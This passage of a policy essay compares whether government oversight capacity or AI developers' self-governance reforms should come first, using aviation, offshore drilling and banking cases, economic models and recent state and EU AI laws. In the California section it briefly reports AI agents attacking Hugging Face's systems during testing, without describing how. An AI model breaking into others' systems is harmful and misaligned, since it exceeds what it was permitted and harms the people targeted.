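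The FAA's penalties were also too small to matter much to Boeing. In 2015 the agency settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing failed to improve. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05 per cent of that.

Experts disagree about whether a more thorough procedure would have helped. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a new version of a plane first certified in 1967, which exempted it from some modern requirements. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation asked experts whether approving it as an entirely new plane would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The committee still wanted reviewers to examine more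 closely how a change affects the rest of the plane and its crew.

Before the 737 MAX flew again, the FAA required Boeing to stop MCAS from relying on one sensor and from activating repeatedly, two of the safety issues the agency had listed (FAA, 2021). In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required companies to disclose critical safety information and gave the FAA a say in who could act as a representative. These changes mainly concerned design. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it, and the head of the FAA later admitted that the agency had been too hands-off in overseeing Boeing's factories.

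### An agency that leased the seabed and inspected the rigs

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and regulated drilling safety. It let the companies make most decisions about how to drill a well. Its inspectors could visit rigs and its staff reviewed permits, but federal rules did not cover some of the most dangerous steps.

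On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig were preparing to seal BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The project was late and over budget. To test the cement at the bottom of the well, the crew lowered the pressure inside and watched for signs of oil or gas entering. The pressure rose again, and they should have concluded that the cement had failed. Instead, they explained the reading away and continued replacing heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. The well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers. No federal rule required the pressure test or specified how to interpret it.

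MMS inspectors would have struggled to judge such a decision anyway. A staff paper for the presidential commission on the spill criticised their outdated training, scarce resources and closeness to the industry (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010). William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, said that federal regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast of the profoundly sophisticated technologies" used in deep water.

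The agency still depended on BP after the blowout. It had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's attempts to stop the leak, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). One of them compared the job to standing in a hurricane. Snow's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (2010) reports that the government brought in experts from other agencies and industry once the limits of MMS's knowledge became clear. But BP was unprepared too. Its only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill another well, which takes months.

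MMS also had a reason not to scrutinize drilling too closely. It collected money from the wells it regulated, so slowing drilling could reduce government income. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission concluded that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". A lack of major accidents had also given the industry and the government a false sense of security.

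The Interior Department later divided MMS into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. It also made companies run safety management systems, which MMS had considered requiring since the early 1990s but had left voluntary. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling went further and proposed an independent safety agency, paid for by the industry, and an industry safety institute modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

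The two bodies would have compensated for each other's weaknesses. Industry engineers could keep up with new technology more easily than civil servants, while the agency could stop a company that ignored its peers. The commission wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, because a lobbying group would find it hard to criticise its members. But in 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up its own safety centre.

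### Twenty people for five investment banks

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to let large investment banks use their own mathematical models, instead of the SEC's standard formula, to calculate how much capital their brokerage businesses needed. In return, the parent company would let the SEC supervise the whole group. Banks had another reason to join: the European Union would restrict their operations there if they had no equivalent supervisor at home.

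Seven firms joined. The Federal Reserve already supervised Citigroup and JP Morgan, so the SEC directly supervised the other five: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) lists about 13 monitors, who worked in teams of three, and seven inspectors. That was four people per bank, roughly twice what the American AI testing centre could afford per leading developer.

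The monitors learned a good deal from meeting the banks regularly and reading their financial reports. Before Bear Stearns joined, they knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded the bank's own limits. They also learned that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and sat at the same desk as the traders they were supposed to check. But the monitors did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings, and they missed chances to press it to fix its risk management.

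They also left its borrowing alone. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of roughly 3 per cent in the value of its assets could have wiped out that capital. It nevertheless met the programme's 10 per cent capital requirement, which used a different measure:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has $3 of capital and $100 of assets. If the assets appear safe, the calculation might count them as only $25, so the bank's ratio is 12 per cent and it passes. If the calculation underestimates the risk of mortgages, the bank can pass while holding far too little capital. A finance professor working for the inspector general found no sign that the SEC pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. Officials acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the firm's ratio stayed above 10 per cent.

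Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 when lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral. Earlier that month it had $21 billion in cash and other assets it could easily sell, and the SEC required only $5 billion. But the SEC's requirements assumed that a bank in trouble could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had a more cautious test of its own, which looked at cash flows over 60 days and did not assume that such loans would always be available. The SEC had relied on the banks' own models to calculate their capital, but it did not adopt this test.

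The SEC's staff replied that Bear Stearns had followed normal industry practice and that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. The inspector general did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse.

Afterwards the SEC asked for money to expand the programme from about 25 people to 40, and for a law making supervision compulsory. But in September 2008 Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley chose to come under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC ended the programme days later, when it had no investment banks left to supervise, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* points out.

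SEC chairman Christopher Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. But Citigroup needed a government rescue that November even though it had been under compulsory Federal Reserve supervision all along.

### Is delegation itself to blame?

These cases are well known because they ended in disaster, so we can't tell from them how often delegation fails. Delegation's longer record in aviation is much better. The FAA relied on company employees for decades while flying became safer, and the House committee acknowledges significant safety advances in the 20 years before the crashes. Large American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Better technology, training and accident investigation probably explain most of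 this improvement, but it would have been hard to achieve if delegation were inherently reckless.

Boeing's own checks sometimes worked too. In May 2017 the company suspended 737 MAX flights after its engine supplier warned of possible defects, and sent about 30 engines back for inspection. Boeing could act within days because it had the planes, the engineers and a direct relationship with the supplier. Replacing delegation with government inspection would have lost some of these advantages over the FAA.

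Delegation also lets officials concentrate on what matters most, but only if they know what that is. Suppose a new plane involves 1,000 design decisions, one of them is dangerous, and the regulator has time to examine 50. If it chooses at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of examining the dangerous one. If the company lists 100 decisions as new or critical, including the dangerous one, and the regulator picks its 50 at random from that list, the chance rises to 50 per cent. But if the company describes the dangerous decision as routine and leaves it off the list, the regulator will not examine it. Boeing's description of MCAS had a similar effect.

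A regulator can therefore delegate most of the checking but should be careful about letting the company decide what counts as new. An AI developer could also describe a major change as a routine update, and officials would need enough expertise to challenge that description. They would have less experience to draw on than the FAA, which can learn from many years of flights and accident investigations.

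### Too little capacity or too little will?

An agency lacks capacity if its officials can't find a danger or don't have the power to deal with it, and it lacks will if they could act but choose not to. Officials often hold back because their agency isn't independent enough, though they may also do so because they trust a company too much.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agency would have made the same decision with twice as many experts. More specialists might have noticed what MCAS could do, but the managers who overruled the existing specialists might have overruled the new ones too. At MMS, better-trained inspectors would probably have found more dangers, but they would also have needed stronger rules. The SEC already knew about Bear Stearns' main weaknesses, so more staff would probably have made less difference there.

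| Regulator | Evidence of too little capacity | Evidence of too little will |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Too few specialists on MCAS, who knew too little about it | Managers overruled their own experts |
| MMS | Outdated training, few resources and gaps in the rules | The agency earned money for the government from drilling |
| SEC | About 20 people for five banks, and membership was voluntary | Officials saw warning signs and did not press the bank |

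If the main problem is a lack of capacity, the first step is to hire and train experts and require companies to tell the regulator more. If the regulator lacks the will to act, new experts may only produce more warnings for their managers to ignore. Better first steps would then be to separate safety oversight from revenue or industry promotion, make managers explain in writing why they overrule specialists, and set a deadline for acting on a serious warning. These steps need few engineers but may need a new law, which the people who benefit from a compliant agency will oppose.

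The two problems can also cause each other. Managers who trust a company may see no reason to hire people to check it. In the FAA survey, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, which suggests that its shortage of experts was partly a choice. Inexperienced officials may also look timid when they are unsure whether they are right, since an official who can't follow a bank's models will find it hard to insist that the models are wrong.

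People inside Boeing and Bear Stearns recognised important weaknesses before their regulators acted on them. A Boeing representative asked about the single sensor, and Bear Stearns had a more realistic test of whether it could survive a crisis. Governance reform can help such people speak up, but Boeing's representatives already had official status and still didn't pass on what they knew.

If an auditor hired by an AI company under the White House Accord finds a serious danger, the auditor could be in much the same position as a Boeing representative. A law could require the auditor to report the danger directly to a named official and forbid the company to retaliate. The official would need the technical knowledge to understand the warning and the authority to delay a release during an investigation.

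## When does one order do better than the other?

Economists call two things complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. An auditor who can spot a danger and an official who can delay a release are complements, because each is more useful when the other is in place. Government capacity and developer reform could be either. They are substitutes if government testers only find flaws that a company's own staff would have fixed anyway, and complements if the company's records show officials where to look.

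When the two reforms are substitutes, little is lost if the second never happens, so it makes sense to start with whichever is quicker. When they are complements, much of the benefit arrives only once both are in place, so a first step that prevents the second is a bad one. Research on polluters explains how an early step can prevent a later one, and research on climate policy explains how it can make a later one easier.

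### Cleaning up to avoid a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid being regulated. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), people who want a law must find each other, raise money and lobby, and they will do this only if the law would be worth the money and effort. Companies can act first, so that a law would add too little to justify the campaign.

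Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost $30 million. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up $70 million better off. But if companies voluntarily provide benefits worth $71 million, the law would add only $29 million, and people stay at home. In symbols, companies avoid the law if:

B − V < F

where B is the value of the law to the public, V is the value of the voluntary measures and F is the cost of the campaign. An established company usually keeps a competitor out by making the market less attractive to enter. Here, companies keep the public out of politics by treating it better.

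The public does not lose from this bargain in the example, since it gets $71 million instead of $70 million, but it has to know what the voluntary measures are worth. People can check a factory's emissions more easily than the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so a developer might offer safety measures worth $20 million that appear to be worth $71 million. Companies can also offer less when campaigning is expensive. If the campaign cost $80 million, voluntary benefits of $21 million would be enough to prevent it. A developer can also withdraw a voluntary measure after its critics have moved on.

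Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by releasing less. This supports the idea that companies act under threat of a law, but it is weaker evidence that they succeed in avoiding one. Places where conservation groups are growing may also have customers or local officials who press companies to pollute less. The kind of threat may matter, since Short and Toffel found that companies were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat of penalties.

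Whether a company gains from being able to regulate itself may depend on whether a regulator already exists. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a company facing activists who can boycott it. With no regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company, because activists keep up the boycott in the hope of winning concessions. When a regulator is present, the company regulates itself to avoid public rules, while activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. The model also implies that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. For AI, this suggests that pressure on developers can win useful concessions even when no law is expected, and that people should be more suspicious of a company's reforms when a law is close.

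### Does self-regulation lower support for a law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments measuring how American voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes.

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. Activists and officials reacted this way even though they think about regulation more than most voters do and might have been harder to reassure. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

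Malhotra thinks this helps explain why companies do more than the law requires. In Stanford GSB (2019), he notes evidence that customers care mostly about price, so a good image may not bring in enough sales to cover its cost. A company may instead be trying to persuade voters, activists and politicians that further rules are unnecessary. Stock exchanges, for example, might use circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price movements, partly to discourage the government from introducing a tax.

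If people react to AI as they did to pollution, one developer's promise is less likely to prevent a law than an industry-wide agreement. A safety programme protects the public better when every developer joins, but that is also when it seems most likely to replace a law. The White House Accord, which six large companies signed, comes closer to covering the industry than Anthropic's original safety framework did.

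But a person who becomes less supportive of a law in an experiment may still vote for it after an accident. Other experiments have found that company action can also increase support for legislation by drawing attention to a problem, though the effect varied with people's political views. Some AI developers are asking Congress for compulsory testing, which suggests they aren't simply trying to avoid regulation, though they may still prefer a weak law to a strong one.

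### How climate policies prepared the way for stricter ones

Economists generally regard a carbon price as the cheapest way to reduce emissions, but governments often can't introduce a high one straight away. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) argues that governments can start with policies that remove the obstacles to stricter ones. A longer version of the argument, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), draws on Germany and California to describe four obstacles, each of which may have a counterpart in AI.

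| Obstacle to a stricter policy | How an earlier climate policy reduced it | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | German support for solar power gave manufacturers a market in which to learn | Voluntary audits make compulsory ones cheaper |
| Strong opponents and few supporters | Renewable energy companies became a lobby for climate policy | Auditors and insurers come to favour compulsory checks |
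| Officials' lack of expertise | Germany's environment ministry learned from running a renewable energy law | Officials learn from handling incident reports |
| Fear that other places will do nothing | Other American states could copy California's stricter vehicle standards | Other states copy one state's disclosure law |

German officials gained much of their expertise by administering a modest law. The government created the environment ministry in 1986 after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and its staff knew little about energy policy at first. In 1991 the ministry took charge of a law that supported renewable electricity. By 2000 its staff had learned enough to design a more ambitious one, and from 2003 the ministry led Germany's work on the European carbon market. Officials at California's air pollution agency, like those at the FDA, also learned by doing related work. The agency had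 regulated air quality for decades before it took on climate policy.

Early policies can also create supporters for later ones. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that the first steps are often the hardest, because climate policy threatens powerful companies before any strong group benefits from it. By 2010, renewable energy companies, investors and some utilities in California had reason to defend the state's climate law, and they helped defeat a ballot measure that would effectively have repealed it. An AI audit requirement might create a similar group of supporters, since audit firms would lose business if legislators repealed it.

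But the new supporters may resist the next step. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that German renewable energy companies opposed replacing their subsidies with a stricter carbon price. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner also warn in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (2017) that early climate policies can give companies excessive profits and lock a country into poor choices. Private AI auditors could similarly welcome a law that required companies to hire them, then fight a proposal to have government engineers do the work. One precaution is to give an early policy an expiry date, so its beneficiaries have to argue for keeping it.

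Gradual tightening seems to be common. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found a consistent pattern of policies leading towards carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. But governments may just adopt easy policies before hard ones, and the easy policies may do nothing to bring about the later ones. To show that an early policy helped, researchers would have to identify an obstacle, show how the policy reduced it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues admit that this is very difficult.

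Under their theory, the first reform should be whichever one removes the main obstacle to the other, so neither government nor developers always come first. If legislators hesitate to pass an AI law because officials couldn't enforce it, the first step is to hire officials who can. If officials are ready but companies keep no useful records, it is better to begin with the companies.

### A comparison with invented numbers

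A simple calculation can show how much the order might matter. All its numbers are invented to show which assumptions affect the result most.

Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year. Building government capacity takes three years and by itself cuts harm by 10 per cent. Developer reform takes one year. By itself, it cuts harm by 20 per cent in its first year and by 10 per cent afterwards, because companies loosen their rules once the pressure fades. With both in place, harm falls by 60 per cent, so the reforms are strong complements. The same people carry out both reforms, one after the other.

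| Year | Government first | Developers first | Government only | Developers only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 470 | 440 | 570 | 540 |

Both orders finish at the end of year 4, and harm is the same after that. Starting with developers prevents 30 units of harm, all in years 2 and 3, when the government would still be hiring if it went first.

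Now suppose that developer reform reassures legislators, and that there is a probability p that they never build government capacity as a result. Harm then stays at 90 in years 5 and 6 instead of falling to 40, which adds 100 units. The expected total for developers first becomes:

440 + 100p

This exceeds 470 if p is above 0.3. So a funder who believed these numbers should start with developers unless doing so carried more than a 30 per cent risk of blocking the government's part.

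The probability p should include only the extra risk that comes from letting developers go first, not the chance that legislators would refuse to fund an agency whatever companies do. If they did refuse, the government-first plan would waste three years and start developer reform late, for a total of 570, while the developers-first plan would total 540. The refusal adds 100 units to either plan and leaves developers first ahead by 30, so on these numbers pessimism about Congress is not a reason to choose the government-first plan.

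If company reforms made legislators more likely to act, p would be negative and the developers-first order would have a larger lead. The history of climate policy suggests this might happen, but the experiments on voluntary programmes suggest the opposite.

Building capacity first has a matching risk. Companies might decide that government tests are enough and never reform themselves, or a campaign that has just won an agency might have no energy left to campaign for anything else. If the probability of this is q, the expected total for government first is 470 + 100q. Developers first then loses its lead only if:

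p > 0.3 + q

If q is 0.2, for example, p must exceed 0.5. People who worry that company reforms will make legislators complacent should therefore ask whether a government agency would make companies complacent too.

### Which assumptions change the answer?

The result depends heavily on how well the reforms work together. If the two together cut harm only by the sum of their lasting separate effects, 20 per cent, losing government capacity would add 20 units of harm over six years. Starting with developers saves 30, so it would still be the better order even if it were certain to block the government's reform. The concern about blocking is therefore strongest for people who think each reform needs the other.

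Faster hiring would strengthen the case for starting with government. If capacity took two years instead of three, the totals would be 410 with government first and 390 with developers first. A blocked reform would also do more harm, because the public would lose three years of the combined benefit. Starting with developers would then stop being the better order at a p of about 0.13, assuming q is zero.

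Researchers could estimate some of the inputs from evidence fairly soon. The British and European testing bodies have recruitment records that would help show how long capacity takes to build. Researchers could also track companies' safety frameworks from year to year to see how quickly they are weakened. Anthropic's record suggests that some fading is realistic, though a looser framework doesn't necessarily mean 10 more units of harm.

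The effect of each reform on harm is much harder to estimate. Developers often sell the same model in several countries, so comparing harm in a well-regulated country with harm elsewhere may reveal little. Researchers might instead count the serious flaws that companies fix before release, with and without officials involved. This would suggest whether company and government testers find the same problems, and so whether the reforms complement each other.

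Researchers could estimate p by examining how often voluntary programmes in other industries led to laws and how often they replaced them. But companies tend to adopt such programmes when a law already looks likely, so industries with voluntary programmes might get laws more often than those without, even if the programmes made those laws less likely. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which information people see, but experiments measure opinions and can't give the probability that a legislature will act.

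### What shorter AI timelines change

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as being able to transform society. They affect the comparison between the two orders partly by changing how many years count. Someone who expects AI to transform society in three years may count only those years, thinking that today's institutions will matter little afterwards.

Over three years, government first leads to 300 units of harm and developers first to 270. Capacity would not have been ready in time under either plan to add anything to developer reform, so blocking it costs nothing and developers first wins whatever p is. Over ten years, which is the period Winter and Bullock have in mind, the totals are 630 and 600. But a blocked reform now costs 50 units in each of six years, or 300 altogether, so developers first loses its lead at a p of only 0.1 if q is zero.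 For any period of T years longer than four, developers first loses its lead if:

p − q > 0.6 / (T − 4)

So far, the underlying harm in the example has been the same every year, but rapid progress in AI could make later years far more dangerous. If harm without any reform starts at 100 and doubles every year for six years, starting with developers would prevent 80 units of harm in years 2 and 3, but blocking government capacity would add 2,400 in years 5 and 6. The threshold for p would fall from 0.3 to about 0.03.

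Short timelines can therefore support either order. They favour reforming developer governance first if the worst danger comes before a government could be ready, but if the danger comes just afterwards, they make it more serious for the first reform to block the second. If nearly all the harm would happen in year 5 or later, the harm prevented in earlier years hardly matters, and the better order is the one in which the first reform is less likely to block the second. Two people who expect equally fast progress could disagree about the order because one fears an accident in year 2 and the other a catastrophe in year 6.

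A government could also respond to short timelines by first building the parts of its capacity that take the least time, such as an office that receives incident reports. The example treats capacity as useless until it is complete, which makes the government-first order look slower than it would need to be.

### What if both reforms start together?

If separate teams start both reforms at the same time, developer reform is ready after one year and government capacity after three. Harm is 100, 80 and 90 in the first three years and 40 in each of the next three, for a total of 390. That is 50 units less than if developer reform goes first and 80 less than if government capacity does. The total amount of work is the same, and a second team is needed only for the first year, until developer reform is finished.

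Starting together is less attractive if the same people have to do both jobs. Suppose they split their time equally until developer reform is ready, which now takes two years. They then work full time on government capacity and finish at the end of year 4, no sooner than if they had done one job at a time. Harm totals 450, slightly more than if they had done developer reform first, because the benefit of that reform arrives a year later.

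Starting both reforms at once helps most when they need different people, such as lawyers for one and engineers for the other. If both need the same few engineers, someone still has to decide which reform gets them first.

Starting both reforms together might also reduce the risk of voluntary promises blocking government oversight. A legislature that has already hired and funded staff would have to cancel that work before promises could replace it, whereas one that hasn't begun can just do nothing. But an agency with staff and no powers could reassure people much as a company's promise does, so this protection depends on legislators continuing to build the agency after the first staff arrive.

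## How do current laws combine the two reforms?

Most recent laws on frontier AI give companies duties first and add stronger checks later. The European Union waited a year between the two. California required safety frameworks from January 2026 but won't publish its criteria for certifying outside verifiers until 2027. The laws' early record shows some of the problems that can arise with this order of reforms.

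### "Trust but verify" in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them choose how to manage catastrophic risks. In return, they must disclose what they do, so that officials can learn to check it.

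California's law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

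Large developers must also send that office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give officials some information about what happens before a release.

As an analysis by the California State Assembly explains, SB 53 only requires developers to say whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It does not define what makes a framework good. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the law makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this.

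The "verify" half is less developed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

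Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Although officials can learn a great deal from developers' documents, the legislature would therefore have to pass a new bill to change whom the law covers.

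AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But the state still has to hire people to read the disclosures.

### What California learned in the first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future AI policy. It warns that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. It concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents.

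California officials said the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The incidents that must be reported under the law mainly involve death, injury and harm from catastrophic risks, whereas this was a break-in to computer systems. Legislators had also been thinking mainly about models already in use. The findings in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but OpenAI was still testing some of the models involved in the attack.

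Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It directed officials to consult national experts on several changes, including widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover losses of control. Two months later, the experts also recommended cutting the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. California therefore learned and responded fairly quickly, but the evidence came from outside the reporting system the state had built to collect it.

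The state has also acted under its law against unfair business practices, which is much older than SB 53. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that law to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, and he is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Even 1,000 violations would cost only $2.5 million, so the court order would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalty.

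The lawsuit shows that a government can use the courts as a backstop before it has an AI regulator. But Bonta could sue only after the attack, the court may reject his claims, and he will probably need technical experts to prove that OpenAI should have seen the danger.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois built on California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Legislators considered requiring outside evaluations, but dropped the requirement from the final law after fierce opposition.

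Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires independent audits every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the law (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*). The delay until 2028 gives audit firms time to hire and agree on methods, but it won't produce good auditors unless somebody uses that time to train them.

The EU's AI Act covers more models than any of these state laws. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate smaller models too. It also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

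| Law | What it requires | Who checks | Powers | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | New state office; attorney general enforces | Assessments, annual reports and civil penalties | January 2027 |
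| Illinois SB 315 | Developers publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits | Independent auditors | Compulsory audit, but no full-shutdown provision | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the riskiest models assess and reduce systemic risks | AI Office | Access to models, corrective orders and fines | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 813 | State creates a way to certify verification organisations | Government Operations Agency certifies them | Verifiers recommend ways to reduce risks | Application criteria due by May 2027 |
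| California AB 1405 | State creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their conduct | Government Operations Agency | Standards for independence and integrity | Agency's deadline is December 2027 |

The EU's year without enforcement had some effect on companies. Most leading American developers signed its code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties, before the Commission could fine anybody, though Meta refused. The regulator benefited less. The AI Office struggled to get access to some models that year and was still short of engineers when its enforcement powers took effect. Delaying enforcement helps build capacity only if the government hires during the delay.

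### Private regulators with a government licence

Governments could also focus less on their own hiring and license private organisations to do much of the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed this idea, which they call "regulatory markets". In their proposal, elected governments decide what safety outcomes they want, and private regulators apply for a licence by showing how they would achieve them. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so regulators have a reason to find better and cheaper methods. The government checks the results and can take away a licence.

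Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, explain that neither governments nor companies could do this alone, because governments lack technical knowledge and companies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept. Their main historical example is American finance, in which a private body called FINRA regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA can rely on settled financial rules, but an AI verifier would have to invent many of its tests.

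*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly. He also argues that frontier developers are few enough to oversee without "a massive near-term boost in state capacity".

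Ball's bargain gives up part of one reform to obtain another. The protection would remove much of the pressure that liability creates when customers misuse a model. To make up for that, the certifier would have to demand better safeguards than the threat of lawsuits would have produced. If the certifier were lenient, the public could lose that pressure without getting better safeguards.

Hadfield and Freedman cite an Ohio bill that would offer less protection. A developer that submitted to a licensed verifier would be presumed in court to have taken reasonable care, but a victim could overturn that presumption with evidence of carelessness. Insurers might also charge verified developers less, and government departments might buy only from them. These rewards could attract developers to verification without removing their liability.

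California took up the idea in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which would review AI models and recommend ways to reduce their risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. The executive order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 only for publishing the application criteria and procedures, so developers will probably wait longer for the first certified verifier.

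The experts' November recommendations go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If the legislature adopts the whole plan, California will have moved from disclosure to private verification to state standards in a few years.

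### Who checks the checkers?

A verifier that depends on developers for work has a reason to keep them happy. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under the November recommendations, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and should consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Assigning auditors would address this pressure more directly, because a strict auditor would no longer risk losing the client to a lenient one.

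Revocation works only if officials can recognise a bad audit. Suppose a verifier would earn an extra $5 million by going easy on a developer, but would lose a licence worth $40 million if the state found out. Leniency stops being profitable when the chance of getting caught exceeds 5/40, or one in eight. The state would therefore need to repeat more than one audit in eight if a second examination always exposed leniency, and more than one in four if it did so only half the time.

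The best argument for licensing private regulators when public experts are scarce is that a small government team can influence many audits by repeating a few of them. But the team must be good enough to find what the auditor missed. California has given the certification work to its Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, so the agency will have to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models.

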